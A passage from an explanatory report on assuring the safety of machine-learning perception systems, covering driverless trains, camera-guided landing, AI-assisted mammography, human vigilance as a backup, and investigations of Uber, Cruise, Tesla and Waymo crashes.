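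### Narrowing the operating domain

SMIRK met its requirements partly because they apply only within 80 metres. Beyond that distance, even with the monitor, the detector raised false alarms in 1% of images, ten times the limit. It also missed 24% of the children there, because a distant child covers very few pixels.

The low speed limit makes up for accuracy that the model doesn't have. At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, so a standing pedestrian is within 80 metres by the time SMIRK has to decide. At 100 km/h, the car would cover 111 metres in that time, and the developers would need a detector that worked at longer range, a better camera or a later decision.

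Narrowing the operating domain works only if something keeps the car within it. SMIRK's monitor is poorly suited to this because it runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian. If darkness hides the pedestrian from the detector, the monitor never checks the image. An earlier version checked whole images and showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but the researchers replaced it because it could not distinguish geometric objects from pedestrians. A real car would need a separate check on light and weather, or a driver who knew when not to rely on the automatic brake.

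### safe.trAIn, a driverless regional train

Driverless metros have run for years on closed tracks, but people, cars and fallen trees can get onto an ordinary regional line. The German project safe.trAIn, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025, studied how to assure the safety of a system that detects such obstacles. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, states that the aim was to show how a safety case could work in principle, not to complete one. The partners planned to gather the evidence in a simulated test field because test runs on a working railway are expensive and hard to arrange.

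In *safe.trAIn*, a Siemens presentation, Zeller (2025) translates the safety target, "overall as good as driver", into a failure rate of 1% per demand, which means the system may miss one obstacle in a hundred (99% recall). The rate is defined per encounter rather than per hour because regional trains rarely meet an obstacle. The target is lenient enough to test, since about 300 independent encounters without a miss would support it at 95% confidence. Zeller does not report a measured failure rate.

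European rules allow a simpler approval process if a vision system has functions and interfaces similar to those of the train driver it replaces, but few measurements of how well drivers detect obstacles were available for comparison. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, published 711 measurements from controlled experiments, including reaction times and the distance to the obstacle for different speeds, obstacle sizes and colour contrasts. Distance matters as much as the share of obstacles detected, because a person detected too late counts towards recall but may still die.

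#### Several ways to detect an obstacle

The safe.trAIn design combines lidar, a camera, satellite positioning and a map. Some of its obstacle detectors use machine learning and one does not. Another trained model finds the track, so that the system can distinguish a person on the rails from one beside them. Fusion software combines the results, and monitors check the components during operation.

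The designers added this redundancy to lower the miss rate, so that no single detector needs 99% recall. As with the braking car, a shared cause could still make several detectors fail at once.

Besides redundancy, the safety case rests on the development process, an understanding of why the system gives its answers, testing, and monitoring in service. In one check of the model's reasoning, the researchers measured how strongly the concepts "vehicle" and "human on rail" influenced its recognition of obstacles. The scores were identical, which Zeller attributes to context shared by both kinds of scene. A model that relies on context could pass an accuracy test and still miss a person in an unusual place.

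#### The gaps that remained

The partners based the safety argument on a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", such as wrong labels or poor performance in rare situations. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) demonstrates the method on the track detector. Engineers break each concern into specific goals, define requirements they can check, and collect evidence that the system meets them. Fraunhofer IKS, the research institute that led work on the safety case, describes in *Safe.trAIn* how its researchers joined this evidence into a tree in Goal Structuring Notation.

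Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, identify suitable methods for 17 of the 22 concerns and consider one irrelevant to trains. The project could not show that it had dealt with the other four:

- differences between synthetic and real images;
- unreliable performance in rare situations;
- model uncertainty;
- changes in the data during years of operation.

The first of these undermines the plan to prove safety in simulation, because even excellent simulation results would not show whether the detector worked as well on a real line. The other three concern conditions that the train may meet in service, for which the design relies partly on runtime monitors. Methods for detecting changes in the data exist, but the project had not yet applied them.

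The inspection company TÜV NORD assessed an example safety case. Its final report, *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, concludes that the method seems suitable in principle but needs to be applied more fully and thoroughly, above all to prove that the safety measures are effective. The system had not achieved its required detection range of 600 metres. A train that decelerates at 0.7 m/s² needs about 550 metres to stop from 100 km/h, so a shorter range leaves little room for delay.

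A separate German project, AutomatedTrain, has an easier task. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, a programme to digitise the country's railways, the project's trains drive themselves to and from their parking tracks without passengers, at no more than 40 km/h. With the same braking, stopping from that speed takes only about 90 metres. The signalling system keeps trains apart, so the obstacle detector need not prevent collisions between them. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* reports that one of the trains has demonstrated such a trip. The demonstration supports the choice of a narrower domain, but a successful trip provides little evidence about rare failures.

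### Landing an aircraft with a camera

In aviation, a trained model can do a much smaller share of the task. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a landing system in which the model only finds the runway in the camera image. Conventional software tracks the runway's corners from one image to the next and calculates the aircraft's position. The system also checks that this is the expected runway and that its corners form a consistent shape. The camera supplements GPS and the instrument landing system, which guides aircraft by radio beams.

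Recent test results show why designers would want this support. In the 2026 experiment by Dario and colleagues, a small runway detector gave a wrong output on 20.2% of images under a strict test. With three monitors added, the detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, and they rejected 40.8% of all images. Such a detector could not guide a landing alone. An aircraft with working GPS and radio guidance could ignore the rejected images, but it would still have to detect the wrong outputs that the monitors accepted. At an airport without radio beams, or where someone is jamming GPS, the aircraft would depend far more on its camera.

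European guidance also asks for evidence about how a trained system represents its situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* reports an attempt to provide this evidence. The researchers trained a network to locate points on the runway, then broke its internal activity into simpler components that people could interpret. They separated content, such as the runway's shape, from style, such as lighting, and found that the predictions relied largely on content. This result could be one item of evidence in a safety case. It reduces the likelihood that the model scored well by exploiting accidental features of the test images, but it doesn't establish how often the model is wrong.

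### How the three designs divide the burden

SMIRK and safe.trAIn both use more than one sensor, but the additional sensor has opposite effects in the two systems. Suppose a camera and a second sensor each miss 1% of people independently. If both must detect a person before the vehicle brakes, as in SMIRK, it fails to brake for about 2% of them. If detection by either sensor is enough, it fails for 0.01%. Requiring agreement also removes many false alarms, while accepting either sensor's report lets through the false alarms of both.

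The design choice in SMIRK is reasonable only while an attentive driver can brake. A driverless train has nobody on board to compensate for a missed detection, so its designers need sensors that can back each other up. The landing system is an intermediate case because its camera supplements existing guidance.

The operating limits differ just as much. SMIRK's developers excluded traffic, darkness and bad weather, and could then show very high accuracy with a small detector. The safe.trAIn partners began with ideal conditions but aimed for an open railway, where a single trained model would have much more to recognise. These cases give some support for spending effort on the system when accuracy is hard to raise. They do not show whether improving the model or the system prevents more accidents, since none compares the two for the same effort.

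### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

A safety case can show that a design deals with the gaps its authors identified, but not that they identified every gap. Zeller and Schnitzer make this criticism of SMIRK's safety case, which they call huge even though the operating domain is tiny. They say it may still be incomplete or not detailed enough. They do not claim that their own list of concerns is complete.

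Unidentified gaps are particularly easy to miss in simulation because, as Borg and colleagues point out, nothing appears in their simulated scenes unless they add it. They tested the monitor on spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, so the results don't show how it would respond to a deer or a person pushing a bicycle. They also warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Their safety case and the safe.trAIn example concern research systems, so the arguments can't be checked against years of service.

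People who write safety cases usually want them to succeed. A manufacturer writes one to get a product approved, and its engineers may look harder for evidence in favour than for evidence against. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) recommends deliberately searching for defeaters, meaning anything that would weaken or invalidate a safety claim. The search takes a lot of work and relies on the analysts' imagination, so confirmation bias can affect it as well.

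*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording each challenge, with room for comments from everyone involved. One example challenges the claim that a drone reliably detects all nearby aircraft and other airborne hazards. Writing such doubts into the safety case itself soon makes the argument hard to read. The researchers have published twelve more cards from seven safety-critical systems for other teams to use as a starting point.

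SMIRK's results suggest a card with the claim that the system recognises pedestrians whatever their appearance, and the defeater that the monitor rejects people in work clothes. The developers could respond by adding such clothes to the monitor's training images and repeating the test on other outfits it had never processed. Borg and colleagues examined children separately as the most difficult group, but within 50 metres the monitor caused far more misses of the construction worker. Their published results are detailed enough for an outsider to find this problem and the two conflicting limits on repeated misses.

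Few manufacturers publish that much, so challenging a safety case from outside usually requires an assessor with access to confidential documents. In safe.trAIn, TÜV NORD and TÜV Rheinland both reviewed the example safety case. As project partners, they knew the system well but were less independent than an outside regulator. TÜV NORD still reported serious shortcomings. It also found that assessing a trained system relies less than usual on checking against fixed rules and more on individual expert judgement, so the result depends more on who does the assessment.

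## Trials with human operators and readers

SMIRK's developers accepted that the car would not brake for some pedestrians, because they expected an attentive driver to do so. Many other designs make a person the last check on the perception model. A driver supervises automated steering and braking, a remote operator helps a driverless shuttle out of a situation it cannot handle, and a radiologist decides whether a woman with a suspicious mammogram needs more tests. In the accident formula, q, the chance that nothing else catches the model's miss, depends partly on these people. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that such rules assume reviewers can scrutinise what they approve.

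Retraining the camera's model does not change how well a backup radar works, but it may change how closely a person pays attention. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) therefore analyses each exchange between a person and an AI component as a place where the system can fail. In its example, an AI recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller, who cannot understand it in time. The controller may start ignoring the AI or follow its advice blindly, and either response can cause harm even if the advice was accurate. Such analysis can identify these failures, but only trials with people can show how often they happen.

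### The Swedish mammography trial

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials. One of these, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two screening procedures in 2021 and 2022.

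In the standard screening group, two radiologists read every woman's images. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had to examine the images before turning the marks on. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of scores for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they always made the final decision.

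*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers detected and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers diagnosed between screenings, after a normal result.

| Result | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
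| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI-supported procedure detected more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, had found the same reduction in interim results from the first 80,000 women. In the full trial, cancers between screenings were 12% less common, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that up to 20% more would be acceptable, so the procedure narrowly passed their main test.

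The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% partly reflects the larger number of cancers found in the AI group. The published rates correspond to 82 cancers between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the other, so the AI group's 80.5% is 338 out of 420 cancers and the other group's 73.8% is 262 out of 355. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 65 more, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. Many of these were probably tumours that standard screening would have found in a later round, and a few may never have caused harm. Without those 65, the AI group's share would be 273 out of 355, or 76.9%, so less than half of the gain reflects cancers that would otherwise have appeared before the next screening. Early detection may still be valuable, since Hernström and colleagues report that the additional cancers were mainly small invasive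 tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that low-grade early cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase.

### How much of the gain came from the model

The trial compared two complete procedures. The AI group had a different number of readers per examination, and those readers knew the risk score, could turn on the AI's marks and had special instructions for the highest scores. To measure the effect of each change, researchers would need more groups, such as one in which two radiologists read every examination with the AI's marks.

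Tests of AI without a radiologist suggest that its accuracy alone does not explain the gain. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, researchers set an AI system's threshold so that it raised false alarms as often as the first of two radiologists. At that threshold, the AI detected 68.3% of cancers and the radiologist detected 68.6%.

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* reports a similar comparison on 249,402 Danish screenings. The AI flagged 1,273 of 2,033 cancers and the first radiologists flagged 1,291, but not all the same ones. Among cancers that doctors diagnosed only after a normal screening result, the AI had flagged 117 and the first radiologists 39. Part of this gap is expected, because the radiologists' own decisions determined which screenings counted as normal. The AI could still be a useful backup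 for a radiologist, since the two partly fail on different cases. A second radiologist also helps. Another Danish study, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, found that one radiologist detected 63.7% of cancers and two together 73.9%, with about the same rate of false alarms.

How radiologists use the AI also seems to matter. Hernström and colleagues compare their 29% increase in detected cancers with increases of only 4% to 5% in two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, and suggest that different software and working procedures may both have contributed. The radiologists in MASAI often overruled the AI, which gave 7.2% of examinations the highest score. They recalled only 2.1% of all women, and only 38.9% of those in the extra-high-risk group.

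The increase in detected cancers grew during the trial, from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% overall. Subtracting the interim counts leaves 94 cancers detected with AI and 59 without it among the remaining 26,000 women, a 57% higher detection rate. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it more. The change could also be due to chance, but if it was real, it came from the people, because the trial used the same version of Transpara throughout.

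These results may not carry over to other clinics. Outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* note that the trial took place in one country, used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and involved moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

### Why people miss rare targets

The AI's sorting of examinations also changed how often each radiologist encountered a cancer. In the interim results, radiologists found one cancer in every 14 examinations with a score of 10, but only one in about 5,000 with scores of 1 to 7. Lång and colleagues intended the radiologists to take this into account, expecting fewer misses where cancer was common and fewer false alarms where it was rare. But a single radiologist reading thousands of normal images may miss one of the few cancers among them.

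People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes the experiment that made the effect widely known, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

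Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working clinic miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. With these added, about 1% of the clinic's cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in one laboratory session and missed an average of 12% of the cancers. Because the clinic result rests on only 15 misses among 50 cancers, the true miss rate there could be from 18% to 45%. The radiologists also knew the laboratory session was a test, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

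*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications, found that when targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent" (an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changed. This resembles raising a detector's confidence threshold. Small studies found larger shifts than big ones, so the average is probably too high. The shift was also larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Radiologists rarely get such prompt feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the effect in a clinic.

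Boredom may also explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images, and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. If this holds outside a letter search, keeping people engaged may help more than telling them to be less cautious about reporting a target.

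### Drivers who look and still crash

A driver supervising a car may have nothing to correct for hours, as was usual for test drivers like the one in the 2018 Uber crash. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to avoid.

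Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object. The drivers had been told about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road. Some of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, but requiring hands on the wheel made no difference to how drivers responded. All those who crashed had high trust in the automation. The cause was apparently mistaken expectation, since these drivers saw the object but did not realise in time that they had to act.

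The true crash rate under these conditions could be between 18% and 39%. The experiments show that a designer cannot rely on a driver as a backup just because the driver is watching the road. All the drivers supervised highly reliable automation, so the experiments do not show whether they would have reacted better with a less reliable system.

### When a better model could leave more errors

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model misses 1 pedestrian in 100, and a human supervisor catches 80% of those misses. Out of 1,000 pedestrians, both miss 2. An improved model misses only 1 in 200, but the supervisor has become less alert and catches only 50% of its misses. Now both miss 2.5 in 1,000, so the better model has made the system less safe. In this example, the improved model makes the system safer only if the supervisor catches more than 60% of its misses.

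Laboratory results suggest that people usually do not get worse that quickly. The table uses the miss rates from the original experiment and treats each target as a model error that a person has to find.

| Images with an error | Errors the person misses | Errors left per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

The person catches a smaller share of the errors in each successive row, but far fewer errors remain. Between the last two rows, errors become ten times rarer, while the person's miss rate less than doubles.

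The evidence is less clear for extremely rare errors. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches by players of a game about finding illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If these rates held at exactly 1% and 0.15%, players would miss 0.8 items per 1,000 searches at the higher frequency and 1.1 at the lower one. Most items appeared at other frequencies, so these figures do not establish that players missed more items overall when items were rarer. But such a reversal seems most plausible when errors are very rare, as they must be in a safety-critical system.

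None of these experiments directly tested the effect of model accuracy by giving the same supervisors a worse perception model and then a better one. The errors that remain after retraining, such as missing a person in a dark coat against a dark wall, may also be the hardest for people to spot.

#### Paying people to stay alert

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations, argue that motivating a supervisor becomes more expensive as an AI system becomes more accurate. In an invented example, careful supervision takes effort worth €20 a shift. The model makes a serious error in 10% of shifts, and a careful supervisor catches 80% of these errors while a careless one catches none. The employer can observe only accidents, so it offers a bonus for each shift without one. Being careful raises the chance of earning the bonus from 90% to 98%, so the bonus must be at least €250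 (20 divided by 0.08) to be worth the effort. If the model's errors halve, being careful raises the chance only from 95% to 99%, so the bonus must be at least €500, and the employer pays it after almost every shift.

The result depends on what the employer can observe. If the employer can reward each error the supervisor catches, the reward must still double from €250 to €500, but the supervisor earns it half as often, so the average cost stays at €20 a shift.

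### Keeping the human check effective

Employers can observe more of a supervisor's work by planting test cases. Many countries require airports to insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of bags and to tell screeners immediately when they find one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted cases also help people find real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of 250 images. Adding 50 test images with feedback, either spread out or in one block, increased the share of real targets the students found, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study of seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only bursts of frequent targets with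 feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

Planted cases have two drawbacks. When Becker and colleagues used two kinds of target, people improved mainly on the kind that appeared more often in the test images. Practice on pedestrians in light coats might therefore do little to help people spot pedestrians in dark coats. The method also adds a lot of work when real targets are very rare. In a screening programme with 5 cancers per 1,000 women, raising the share of cancer cases to 10% would require about 106 planted cases for every 1,000 women screened. Planting far fewer would still let a clinic measure how many cancers its radiologists miss, a use that Evans and colleagues recommend.

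Carmakers can monitor drivers' attention with cameras and steering-wheel sensors, but the test-track crashes show that eyes on the road and hands on the wheel are not enough to prevent a crash. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) looked for better warning signs in data from 54 of the same drivers and found three patterns of behaviour before the conflict that were associated with crashing. A car could respond to such patterns by slowing down or ending the automated drive, but developers would first have to check that they also predict crashes among other drivers.

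Designers can also give the person a separate task besides checking the model. In the Swedish trial, radiologists searched the images themselves before turning on the AI's marks, so they still had work to do when the AI was right. In a car, the person could drive, with the automation taking control only if an eye tracker detects distraction. The driver then stays involved but gives up the convenience of automated driving. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* recommends that designers either make the driver's role unmistakable or build automation that does not rely on the driver at all. With the second option, another part of the system has to catch the model's errors.

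## Accident investigations and fleet crash records

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and a person was in the driver's seat. Investigations of such accidents examine real harm, which simulations and laboratory trials can only approximate. Some contain enough detail to work out what a different system would have done with the same detections.

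### Uber, 2018: detected, but without a path

The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the car's data second by second. The sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was 107 metres ahead, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian.

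| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
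| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted paths from an object's earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It assumed, for example, that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It could not calculate speed from the single position left, so it usually predicted that the pedestrian would stay where she was. When the label stayed the same, it predicted that she would move along the neighbouring lane. The radar had estimated her speed at the first detection, but the software lost that estimate 0.4 seconds later, when it treated the lidar's detection as a new object.

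The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was meant to check the hazard while the driver took over, but it gave the driver no alert. By the end of that second, braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

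#### What other designs would have done

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and allowed the braking to increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44 mph, so it had to start braking a little more than 2 seconds before impact. By then the sensors had been detecting the woman for over three seconds. A tracker that kept her earlier positions would probably have had time to detect that she was crossing, however the system classified her.

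The next table compares this change with others. The impact speeds in the second and third rows are rough calculations based on the 22 metres left when the software recognised the emergency, and they ignore any brake delay.

| Change, with the same detector | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Keep earlier positions when the label changes | The car stops, if it predicts the crossing in time |
| Brake at once, even if only to soften the impact | Impact at about 35 mph |
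| Also let braking build up four times as fast | Impact at about 23 mph |
| Leave the factory emergency brake on | No collision in 17 of 20 simulations, and less than 10 mph in the others |
| Have an attentive driver | No collision, or a milder one |

The factory brake was Volvo's own system, with separate pedestrian detection. Uber had disabled it during automated driving because Volvo's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize commands from two systems. The simulations may be optimistic because Volvo ran them and assumed ideal sensors. Volvo also designed the system to work at speeds up to 43 mph and to slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, and the Uber car was still going almost 44 mph when the simulated braking began.

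The driver was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car.

The crash is strong evidence that system design can prevent a death without a better detector, but it doesn't show that a better detector would have been less useful. If the software had consistently labelled the woman a pedestrian, it might have predicted from her movement that she would cross, even away from a crosswalk. Uber later simulated the crash with updated software, which recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That version had both better recognition and better path prediction, so the simulation doesn't separate their effects. A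 more accurate detector, with fewer false alarms, would also have given Uber less reason to suppress braking.

After the crash, Uber removed the braking delay, changed its radar frequency, turned Volvo's automatic emergency braking back on and limited tests to 25 mph. At that speed, and with braking that now builds up faster, the car can stop in about 11 metres, half the distance it had left in Tempe when its system detected the emergency.

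### Cruise, 2023: a fallback that made things worse

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres while pulling over. She survived with serious injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

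The taxi's perception system worked well at first. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports that Exponent found the taxi accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman before the Nissan hit her. About 4.8 seconds before the taxi's own impact, the paths it predicted for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users, so the taxi didn't slow down. A planner designed to slow for a likely crash in the next lane could have done so using the taxi's existing detections.

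The woman entered the taxi's lane 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before impact. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided contact. The taxi was travelling at 18.4 mph, and braking at 8 metres per second squared would stop it in 4.2 metres, leaving about 0.3 seconds for the brakes to respond. The software sent its braking command 0.53 seconds after she entered the lane. By then it was recognising her only intermittently, and it braked because something was occupying the road ahead. The first impact therefore involved both a tracking failure and a slow response.

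The dragging is a clearer case for system design. The software mistook the frontal collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull out of traffic. The car started moving again 0.05 seconds after stopping. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software made this decision because it was wrong about the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her, and the car's own position.

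A rule to stay put after any collision until a person has checked the scene would have prevented the dragging despite all three errors. Remote staff were connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen the quick pullover because of public criticism of stranded taxis blocking traffic. This fallback was part of the system design, and it added to the woman's injuries. Another system function limited the harm by slowing the taxi to a stop when its wheels slipped, although the software did not recognise that a person was underneath. The taxi might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

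Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The higher of these rates is several times the overall US rate of fatal accidents, which is high for a single fault. Cruise wrote that updated collision-detection software would have kept the taxi stationary. It did not explain whether the update identified collisions more accurately or made the taxi stay stopped more often, so the update may have improved perception, the system, or both.

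Both investigations had a conflict of interest. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and Koopman recommends assuming that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Cruise said the woman was thrown onto the ground in front of the taxi, but Koopman found evidence that she was at least partly on its hood.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver must supervise it. It relies entirely on cameras for perception, so Tesla added a monitor meant to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades their images. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating crashes in such conditions.

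NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor either did not detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the agency is examining six more crashes that may be related.

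These crashes appear to combine model and system errors. The model missed a vehicle, the monitor failed to report that the cameras were degraded, and the driver had little or no warning. The monitor relies on the same cameras as the detector, so glare can make both fail together. Tesla's analysis found that an updated monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes. This suggests the update would have been only a partial remedy, although Tesla was judging its own product.

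NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD in March 2026, and it now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The investigation focuses on whether the system detects degraded visibility and alerts the driver with enough time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). The alleged defect is therefore in the monitoring and warning, so a finding against Tesla would not by itself establish that the underlying detector was unacceptable.

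NHTSA was still collecting basic facts in July. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asked which cars had the updates, how long the system takes to warn drivers, and which conditions the system cannot recognise.

#### Two cars stopped on motorways

Two other fatal crashes involved Teslas that had stopped in live lanes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the news site Electrek matched them to Tesla's filings with the regulator. On 6 October 2025, a lorry hit a stationary Model 3 on a Florida motorway and pushed it into a second lorry. On 31 October, a pickup truck hit another stationary Model 3 from behind in Arizona. Both Tesla drivers died. The filings give each car's speed as zero and list driver assistance as verified engaged.

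Tesla redacted the descriptions of the crashes and the software versions, so nobody outside the company can tell why the cars stopped. A false detection could have made them brake, which would be a model error. The software could also have stopped them deliberately because the driver was not responding, which would raise the question of whether stopping in a live lane is an acceptable fallback. The driver may also have contributed. On the public evidence, neither crash supports either side of the dispute over models and systems.

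### Waymo's school buses and flooded roads

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, runs taxis with no human driver. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, but Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped. Waymo explained in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus could move on before its signals ended. In the same description, it said it had designed the software to avoid impeding priority vehicles, so one goal may have interfered with another.

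A car that stops for a bus has probably recognised it, which suggests an error in deciding when to start moving again. But the software could also have misread the lights or lost track of the bus's fold-out stop sign. The public description does not show which happened.

Waymo had difficulty stopping its cars from illegally passing school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated the software on 17 November and believed the cars now performed better than human drivers in these situations. The school district in Austin, Texas, had already complained about an earlier assurance. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer as saying that five of 19 recorded violations came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said updates were in place.

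Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, but Education Week (2026) reports that the violations continued and the district had recorded 23 by late January. The NTSB is investigating the violations, including one on 12 January. Changing software outside the perception model is therefore not always a quick or reliable fix.

The flooding case is easier to classify. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. Waymo wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be impassable and proceeded at reduced speed. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) quotes the recall documents' statement that a car "may slow but not stop". The main error was the car's response to the water it had detected. Better depth estimates might also have helped, since the software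 had identified only a potential danger.

On the same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The company was still developing the permanent remedy when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall of 3,791 vehicles. Changing the operating domain was much faster than changing the driving software, but it reduced service.

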